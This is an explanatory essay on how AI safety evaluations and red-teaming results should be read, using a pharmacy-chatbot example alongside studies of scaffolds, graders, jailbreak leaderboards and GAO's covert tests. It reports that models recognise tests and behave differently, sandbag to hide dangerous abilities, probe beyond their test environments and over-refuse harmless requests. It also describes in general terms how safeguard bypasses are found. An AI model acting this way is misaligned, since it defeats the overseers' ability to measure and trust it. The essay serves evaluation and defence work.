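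In August 2025, OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused as many as 70% of questions in tests of hallucination, or making things up. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. Which company's models scored better would therefore have depended on whether a test counted only false statements or only how many questions the models answered.

A careful researcher can mistake what a test measures. While preparing *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, Gringras publicly registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He later realised that the questions tested factual recall and were unrelated to safety. He added a real sycophancy test and kept the old questions for comparison. A company that made the same mistake could easily have published a sycophancy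 score that actually measured factual recall.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and checking which claims the measurement supports. In her example from biology, researchers conclude that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it than untreated cells. But the treated cells might be producing just as much of the protein and breaking it down faster. The pharmacy chain's 3% has a similar problem, because it measures how often one AI model objected to another's answers.

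### Choosing the inputs

A score also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the pharmacy chain's test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the grader flags 1% of the easy answers and 21% of the hard ones, or 3% overall. With 500 of each, the same chatbot would have scored 11%. Either figure predicts the rate among customers only if the mix resembles what customers ask, which the chain may not know before release. Once it has real conversations, it could build the test from them.

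For this reason, separate scores are often more useful than an average. Anthropic publishes documents called system cards about its models' tests, and one of them has separate sections for harmful requests, harmless requests, harder versions of both, requests in ambiguous contexts, and long conversations.

Testing long conversations matters because many tests consist of a single prompt and answer. Anthropic points out that people can draw harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. This can happen unintentionally. A customer might ask about sleeping tablets, mention several messages later that she has lost her job, and then ask how many tablets are too many. On its own, the last question could come from anyone who wants to avoid an accident. A single-prompt test can't show whether the chatbot connects it with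 what she said earlier.

A test result has external validity if it holds in real use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said the difficulty grows as testers move from a model by itself to a complete system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

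A test can have good construct validity but poor external validity. For example, the pharmacists might grade every answer correctly, but the questions might be worded in ways that no customer would use.

### Fixing the configuration

The configuration is everything about the system that testers hold constant, including the model version, the deployer's instructions, the available tools and any filters. A developer often tests a model by sending it a question directly and recording the answer, but a deployer usually puts the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it work in steps, use tools or divide a task among copies of itself.

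To find out how much this matters, Gringras tested six leading models, as available in February 2026, on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second scaffold uses several agents. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers. Gringras scored 60,112 responses and had registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

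Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one additional bad answer for every 14 questions. This was partly because many of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the list of options when it split them up, so the workers were answering a different question from the one on the test. In a sample of 150 inputs to the splitting step, 75 contained options, but the options reached at most five of the inputs at any worker position.

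Gringras then ran a smaller experiment on question format. Removing the multiple-choice options from otherwise identical questions raised the safety score by 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark and by 4.8 on the bias benchmark. Gringras attributes the increases to the whole measuring procedure and not to the models becoming safer, since the grading changed too. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open ones. A customer comparing published scores from the two formats would have no way to tell whether a difference came from the models or the measurement.

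Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy benchmark, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. A deployer that read only the average for a scaffold could be wrong about whether it raises or lowers its own model's score. Gringras concludes that safety has to be tested in each configuration people will use.

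Gringras built the study's testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, a weakness he discusses at length. He calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model. The map-reduce result held when he excluded Opus. The benchmarks cover fairly mild harms, so the study doesn't show how much the configuration matters in tests for catastrophic harms.

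### Correcting for the grader

The pharmacy's grader makes mistakes too. Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts, and the chain can do this by having pharmacists grade a sample of the same answers. Suppose the pharmacists find that the grader marks 80% of unsafe answers as unsafe (its sensitivity) and 98% of safe answers as safe (its specificity).

The observed rate includes unsafe answers that the grader caught and safe answers that it flagged by mistake:

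observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pharmacy, that is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 ÷ 0.78, which is about 1.3%, so about 13 of the 1,000 answers were really unsafe. The grader flagged 10 of them and missed 3. It also flagged about 20 of the 987 safe answers, so two thirds of the answers it flagged were safe.

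If the grader had flagged 2% of the answers, the formula would give a true rate of zero. This grader wrongly flags about 2% of safe answers, so all of those flags could be errors.

When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. An observed failure rate of 3% would mean a true rate of zero if the specificity were 97%, but about 2.5% if it were 99%. The pharmacists would have to grade roughly 750 safe answers to estimate the specificity to within one percentage point. A chain that has them check only 50 cannot use the formula with much confidence.

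Grader errors also make improvements look smaller. Suppose a new filter halves the true rate of unsafe answers, from 1.3% to 0.64%. The observed rate falls only from 3% to 2.5%, because the false alarms remain. The chain might well drop the filter because it seems to stop only a sixth of the unsafe answers, when it actually stops half.

A poor grader can produce misleading findings as well as imprecise ones. Gringras checked how the study's results would have differed if a simple program that recognises refusals by keywords had replaced the AI judge. Using the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

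### Combining the grades

After grading every response, evaluators combine the grades into a score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's. It audited four benchmarks for AI agents by running them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

One of the four, R-Judge, contains 571 records of what agents did, and the model under test labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 100% and a precision of 52.7%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690.

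The constant answer scored higher than 5 of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records and still scored only 0.702. The refusal problem recurs here because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising that a record is harmless. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

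The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The same model was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, correctly clearing 4% of them. AgentHarm's score doesn't include whether the model refused, so a weak model that tries a harmful task and fails can score as well as one that refuses. The score alone doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, refused the tasks or failed at them.

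Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks measuring different behaviour, not to a fault in any of them. AgentHarm agreed fairly well with another test of compliance with harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). A score from one of these benchmarks is misleading when someone presents it as a measure of the agent's overall safety.

The audit also shows how easily a small comparison can mislead. When Wang and colleagues compared seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They ran each model only once per benchmark, and many of the models are now old, so the exact rankings matter less than the finding that rankings differ between benchmarks.

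Averaging several benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score would distinguish between models and got 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The range of uncertainty ran from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be nearly useless or very good. He advises against basing a release decision on it.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

The pharmacy chain's corrected estimate of 1.3% is below its 2% threshold, but the chain tested only 1,000 questions, and another 1,000 of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. Even if the chain knows the grader's error rates exactly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2.6%, so the chatbot may or may not meet the standard. Testing more questions would narrow the range.

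Anthropic recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. In its own self-harm results, Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and an older model, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2%. If each model had answered 1,000 requests, that gap would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance, while the gap between 98.6% and 98.7% could easily be noise.

Tests with no failures need a separate rule, known as the rule of three. Suppose the chain improves the chatbot, and pharmacists check its answers to 300 new questions and find nothing unsafe. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails with probability p on each question, the probability of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. For 300 questions,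 that bound is about 1%.

For 300 questions, the bound is 1%, well below the chain's threshold. For an error that could kill someone, the chain might want a rate below 1 in 100,000. To show that, it would need 300,000 answers with no such error, which is too many for a pharmacist to read. If the chain uses a grader that catches only 80% of unsafe answers, it needs 375,000, even if the grader raises no false alarms.

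The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers often sample several, but 30 questions asked ten times each are not 300 independent trials. If the chatbot mishandles a question about one drug, it will probably do so all ten times, and if it handles all 30 drugs in the test correctly, the repeats provide no evidence about other drugs. In the worst case, the chain has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%.

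The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. If a chatbot answers a thousand polite questions in English without failing, that does not bound its failure rate on questions in Polish or on questions from people trying to make it fail.

### Scores with and without safeguards

Testing a finished product measures the model and its safeguards together. This is the right way to estimate what customers will encounter, but it can't show how much the safeguards contribute. Suppose two chatbots each give unsafe answers to 1% of test questions, but with their filters off, the first gives unsafe answers to 2% and the second to 40%. If both filters failed, the second would give unsafe answers to 20 times as many of the test questions as the first. Testing without safeguards reveals this risk, and the difference between the scores with and without them is their effect on the test.

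A deployer may also need the score without safeguards because a developer's consumer product may include filters that a company building on the same model doesn't get. The pharmacy cannot switch off the model's refusal training, but it can ask which filters were running when the developer tested the model, and run its own test with and without its own filter.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard that uses a model to predict the consequences of an agent's next action. They compared agents without predictions, agents that received predictions as advice, and agents whose actions the safeguard could block and send back for revision. The agents worked on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

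Advice alone had mixed results. On the digital tasks it raised one model's score for following safety rules by 2.6 points and lowered another's by 3.4. The blocking version did better there, but not everywhere:

| Model | Following safety rules, digital tasks (0–100) | Completing digital tasks (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
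| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Each cell gives the result without the guardrail, then with the blocking version. All four models followed the rules better on digital tasks with the guardrail. On household tasks, Gemini improved greatly and GLM got clearly worse, while the small declines for the other two could be due to chance. A vendor that published only the digital results could truthfully claim that its guardrail helped every model tested.

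The guardrail also had drawbacks. GLM completed noticeably less of its digital work, and the blocking version processed on average 6.3 times as much text per digital task as an agent without predictions. Some deployers would accept these drawbacks for a ten-point gain in following the rules, but they can only decide if someone reports all of these figures.

Zhao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. The guardrail may help partly for reasons other than accurate prediction, perhaps because it interrupts the agent and makes it try again. If so, an interruption that needs much less computation might work as well. Comparing scores with and without the whole guardrail would not have revealed this, since that comparison shows only that the guardrail had an effect.

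Anthropic warns that a model may probe beyond its intended test environment when testers disable the usual safeguards. After incidents of its own, the company strengthened its test environments, temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the results may not predict its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model recognises half of its test cases and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the rest, as it does in real use. The test then shows a failure rate of 1%, half the real rate. If the model instead recognises nine out of ten cases, a 1% failure rate on the test corresponds to 10% in real use. Running more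 test cases would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, or models' recognition that they are being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that this could weaken the evidence from behavioural tests. The company also says that its measurements of this awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Models may understand how they are monitored better than Anthropic thinks, which would make it less certain that they cannot exploit gaps.

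Anthropic also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The model might do this because a person told it to, or on its own, for example to hide a dangerous ability and improve its chances of release. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities would then be falsely reassuring.

These are significant concessions from a company that uses such tests to decide whether to release models. The *Risk Report* gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that the company has failed to notice, is very unlikely in Anthropic's models. But only one of them relies on the assessment of the models' behaviour. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and how the company trained the models in question. Anthropic is also making tests more realistic by basing scenarios on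 transcripts of real internal work.

A model that recognizes a test may behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle might ignore it in the test but obey it in real use.

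So evaluation awareness can bias a score in either direction, and a deployer can't correct for it by assuming the true rate of misbehavior is somewhat higher. In the same study, though, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the score was still useful for choosing between models even though it was a poor estimate of how often each would misbehave.

### Why the tests are still worth running

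The best reply to all these criticisms is that evaluations are inexpensive and repeatable, and that they catch regressions, changes that make a system worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how teams without evaluations discover faults only after release and create new ones when they fix them. With a fixed test, the pharmacy can check a new version of the model overnight, before it can lead a customer to take the wrong dose. If the new version gives 30 unsafe answers instead of 10, the pharmacy can keep the old one.

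A test can be useful for comparing two versions even if its score is wrong. The pharmacy's grader overcounts unsafe answers for both versions. As long as its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the observed difference between the versions is 0.78 times the true one, so a large deterioration will still show up. Similarly, an unrealistic mix of questions gives the wrong overall rate but can still reveal that the new version makes errors about children's doses that the old one didn't.

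Small changes are much harder to detect. With 1,000 questions and an accurate grader, the chain would probably notice if the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 3%. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 1.3%, it would need about 20,000 questions for each version. The chain could afford that many with an AI grader, but waiting for enough customers to be hurt to reveal the same increase would be too expensive and unacceptable.

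Developers also use evaluations for more than the final decision. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies running them throughout development so that they can fix weaknesses during training. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind adds manual red teaming. A crude test that finds a real fault during training is useful even if nobody would trust its score as a measure of risk at release.

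This defence works only while the test's errors stay roughly constant, and a new model can change them. The model may write in a style that confuses the grader, or be better at recognising tests. OpenAI notes that environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A fixed test also covers only the failures that someone thought to include, and developers may gradually train their models to do well on that test.

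So a sudden jump in unsafe answers is a good reason for the pharmacy to hold back an update while pharmacists read the flagged answers. If the rate drops sharply, they should read a sample of the answers that passed, in case the new model has merely become better at satisfying the grader.

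## Adversarial testing and what its results are worth

The pharmacy chain can learn a lot from a fixed test about how a safeguard handles customers with honest questions, because those customers have no reason to keep rewording them until they get through. A fraudster does have a reason, so in red teaming, testers imitate him by using what they learn from one attempt in the next.

A filter's block rate measures single attempts, so it overstates how well the filter stops someone who keeps trying. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, which take five hours at one per minute, the chance is 95%. Someone who learns from the refusals will need fewer attempts, and may also find a bypass that works on many other requests. They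 and anyone they tell can then reuse it without searching again.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed test can miss large differences between models' safeguards. The researchers work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards of leading models. When they sent undisguised harmful requests about chemistry and explosives, every model refused almost all of them, so a test made of those requests would have rated the models about equal. When they searched for ways around the safeguards, they found hundreds of reusable bypasses for two of the four current models and none for the other two.

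Adding known attacks to a fixed test helps, but the list soon goes out of date. Timm and colleagues adapted published methods instead of copying them, because developers patch the versions that circulate widely. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system by the same criteria in ordinary use and under attack, which at least shows the difference between the two scores.

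A pass rate under attack depends on how hard the testers tried, so the effort they needed is a more useful result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems. AISI writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards they examined. A pass-or-fail score would therefore show no progress. But for some kinds of request, the testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to defeat one of two models released six months apart as they needed for the other. Davies describes an improvement of about the same size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

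Davies also reports that a model's general ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² of 0.097), and credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. A deployer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to misuse.

Whether seven hours is enough depends on the attacker. It will deter someone who is merely curious, but someone who has spent months planning a serious crime can easily spare a day.

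### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for developers who want to show that their safeguards are good enough:

1. State the requirement. A usage policy might forbid customers to use the model for cyberattacks. The developer turns this into a claim that testers could prove false, namely that the safeguards prevent customers from doing so. It also says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
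2. List the safeguards. Some keep dangerous people from getting access, such as identity checks. Others stop people who have access from obtaining harmful help. A third group, such as rapid repairs, keeps the rest working as attacks change.
3. Gather evidence. This can include red teaming of single safeguards and of the whole system, fixed tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of the evidence or check it.
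4. Plan to repeat the assessment, since people will discover new bypasses after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down the reasons, and let outsiders criticise them.

The attacker named in the first step matters a great deal. AISI has found a weakness in every system it tested, so no developer could honestly claim to stop every attacker, though a developer might be able to claim that it stops an amateur with a month to spare.

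The last step requires a decision but doesn't specify how many hours of resistance are enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses that question and introduces a longer paper that works out one possible answer.

### Turning testers' hours into expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its central claim is that the expected harm the assistant adds each year does not exceed a chosen threshold for release.

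Experts first write a set of requests that the novice would need answered. Members of a red team then try to get the answers, and the developer records how much each member obtains and how many hours it takes. An answer scores 0 if it is useless and 1 if it is as helpful as the answer the same model would give without safeguards.

Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer lets them carry on and tells them when they would have lost an account. It then adds the time they would have needed to get another, which a different team measures. The developer combines the testers' results to estimate how long the safeguards delay someone who wants any given number of answers.

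The next stage converts delay into harm:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people persist. If p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how many attempts last that long, the average is the integral of p(t) × f(t) over all values of t. The safeguards don't change the help a person needs, only the date by which he gets it. In symbols, if r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

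p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected assistant and subtracts the expected harm if it released no assistant. (The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the second quantity contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since their definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

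The following numbers are invented. There are 10 attempts a year, and a successful one does $1 billion of damage. The red team needs two days to evade the safeguards for every day's worth of answers, so an attacker who spends 90 days makes only as much progress as he would in 30 days with an unprotected assistant.

| How long the person persists | Share of attempts | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
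|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.18% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Expected yearly harm | | $18 million | $350 million | $70 million |

The unprotected assistant would add $332 million of expected harm a year and the protected one $52 million. If the threshold is $60 million, the developer may release the protected version.

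Testers measure only one of the inputs to this result, the delay. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist and how likely they are to succeed. If there were 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the added harm would be $104 million and the assistant would fail, even though the red team's results would be the same.

The delay estimate can be wrong too. If real attackers need only one day of evasion for each day of help, someone who persists for 90 days gets 45 days of help, and someone who persists for 180 gets 90. If 45 days of free use gives a 2% chance of success and 15 days gives none, halving the delay more than doubles the added harm, to $112 million.

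In the example, the attacker also has to spend time on evasion repeatedly. If he instead spends 20 days finding a reusable bypass, he can get unobstructed help for the remaining 70 of his 90 days.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false. For instance, they assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time. They argue that a developer can choose each assumption so that the model overstates the danger. This is harder for independence than for some of the others, because attempts stop being independent once attackers share a bypass, and the developer has no obvious figure to use for how quickly that happens.

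Clymer and colleagues deal with this partly by simulating a reusable bypass that suddenly becomes public after release. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need months to finish their projects, so a developer that repairs the safeguard or restricts access within one month would be in time. This approach doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

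They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and its dollar figures deserve little trust. The method is still better than calling safeguards "robust", because a critic can dispute the figure of 10 attempts a year or the skill of the testers and see how the results change.

### The price of a bypass

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures effort in dollars for models that people use. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. They ran all 1,500 against each model.

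The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested in rounds. Within an area, a combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then at least 12 of 24. If it then worked on at least 54 of all 72 (75%), it counted as a universal jailbreak, or reusable bypass.

| Model | Reusable bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
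|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok, 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. The prices assume random search, so a skilled attacker with the same tools would probably pay less, while someone without the tools would have to build them first. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that the prices measure how hard a bypass is to find rather than what anyone would pay for one. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single price.

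Prices also differ by subject. The cheapest bypass for Grok, in cyber, cost an estimated $24. Each price also applies to only one version of a model. The expert's combinations included ten reusable biology bypasses for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. A deployer that read only the biology result would wrongly conclude that the update had fixed the problem.

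The counts of bypasses may well be too low. AI graders decided whether each answer gave the attacker what he wanted, and Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly reported success for 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If these average error rates applied throughout, a bypass would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to report a 75% success rate. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more bypasses than they counted, but don't think the errors change the comparison between models.

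The graders looked for detailed, relevant answers and did not check whether the instructions would work. The models also had no tools during the tests, so the results are weak evidence about a company's AI agent that can read email and run code, even if the company built it on one of the two models that resisted the attacks.

### Why "none found" is a lower bound

When 1,000 random combinations all fail, the rule of three from the tests before release puts the share that would work below about 0.3%. Someone searching at random should then expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works. Timm and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation, but they also use a run of failures to estimate the minimum effort such a search would likely take. The actual effort could be far greater, and it's possible that no combination works.

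The bound applies only to their way of searching. Of more than 100 million combinations, 0.3% is still some 300,000 that could work. An attacker who chooses better than chance could find one sooner. The expert's failure to find any in 500 tries is somewhat reassuring, but this was one person, who did not tailor the attacks to a particular model.

Timm and colleagues also left out methods that keep adjusting an attack to the target's replies. They explain that such methods take too many resources to run across so many combinations, and that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The two zeros therefore come from a search without the attacks most likely to succeed, and those attacks may still work.

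For a deployer choosing between the four models, the leaderboard is good evidence that two of them are much easier to misuse than the others, but weaker evidence that the other two are hard enough to misuse. FAR.AI says much the same about the minimum standard it published with the results. A model that fails the standard can be broken by methods its competitors already withstand, but passing means only that a model has met the minimum.

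### The GAO's covert tests

A successful attack gives an upper bound on how long the safeguard will delay an equally skilled attacker. If a tester gets through in 12 hours, that bound is about 12 hours.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It reported the tests that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They met refusals, deletions and account suspensions, but got usable information from every chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing.

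FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers did not know about the tests and that outside experts checked the plans. Secrecy made the tests more realistic, because the companies couldn't watch the test accounts more closely than usual. GAO judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that they still contained errors, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match the event it was meant to coincide with.

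*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, recounts that the investigators began with prepared prompts taken from standards bodies and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators succeeded only after they began to respond to each chatbot's replies. All four chatbots would have passed a fixed test that used only the prepared prompts.

OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and, by Brinsa's account, found that three fell short of its current policy. If each answer were scored separately, about 99% of them would have passed. OpenAI and GAO disagree about how much that score leaves out. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added, while GAO maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack.

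Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had helped any more than an ordinary internet search would have. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the work's scope. Without that comparison, the tests show that determined users could get past the safeguards, but not how much danger the chatbots added. GAO ran one test per chatbot and agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between companies. It does not disclose which chatbot gave which answers.

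GAO got through Claude's and ChatGPT's safeguards within hours. A few months later, FAR.AI found no reusable bypass for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. These findings can both be correct because the tests measured different things. GAO needed enough information for one plan, while FAR.AI counted only methods that worked on three quarters of the requests in a whole area. GAO's investigators could also adapt to the replies, which FAR.AI's combinations could not. The models may also have differed, because all four companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since GAO's tests. OpenAI reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

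### Bounties

A red team usually works for a few weeks before release, while the public can keep trying to bypass the safeguards for as long as the product exists. A bounty, a standing offer to pay for bypasses, lets a developer keep learning about them after release. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays people who report bypasses, and also buys bypasses on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend. It adds each bypass to the training data and updates its models and filters every 24 hours. It also uses new reports to update its risk estimate, so it can see when the estimate is approaching the threshold.

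The size of a bounty affects what the developer can conclude when nobody claims it. Suppose a bounty pays $5,000 for a bypass, and a skilled tester who spends 100 hours looking has a one in five chance of finding one. The expected pay is $10 an hour, so few skilled people would try. The bounty could go unclaimed for a year without showing that the safeguard is strong. A developer that wants to cite an unclaimed bounty as evidence should say how many people tried and for how long.

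Repeatedly attacking and repairing safeguards seems to improve them. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested result from more than a year of this work. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter requests and answers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues say the companies' current safeguards have proved much more robust than the earlier ones. But the companies changed their models and filters at the same time, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from red teaming.

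### Hired testers and real attackers

Hired testers may be better at evading safeguards than most criminals. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers choose people with a record of doing so, pay them large sums for success, make sure they own no shares in the company, and give them at least the resources and information a novice would have. If such testers need weeks to evade a safeguard, a typical novice should need longer.

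Deployers also have to consider people who are rarer than the typical novice. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the right idea for defeating a safeguard. A team of 20 testers has a 2% chance of including such a person, while a public of 100,000 almost certainly includes many, and only one of them has to post the idea online. Testers' greater skill makes up for some of this difference, but nobody knows how much. Testers also have to obey the law, so Clymer and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate what criminals could gain from methods that testers cannot legally use. That estimate adds another judgement to a figure that looks like a measurement.

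Red teaming doesn't measure deterrence. A tester risks nothing by trying to break a safeguard, but a real attacker may fear that the developer will report him to the police, and might give up long before he reaches the limit of his ability.

### What reaches the public

Deployers mostly see the results that somebody decided to publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how confidentiality agreements stop researchers from disclosing weaknesses and how developers have an incentive to play down what researchers report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in more open testing, but he also has direct experience of how developers handle such reports.

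Even honest results can mislead if a company publishes only some of them. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of surviving a week's attack. If the company commissions four independent week-long tests, there is a 94% chance that the safeguard will survive at least one. A customer who sees only that result will learn almost nothing from it.

Governments also withhold results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays reports from people familiar with the matter that officials never published the study, to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. The agency declined to comment.

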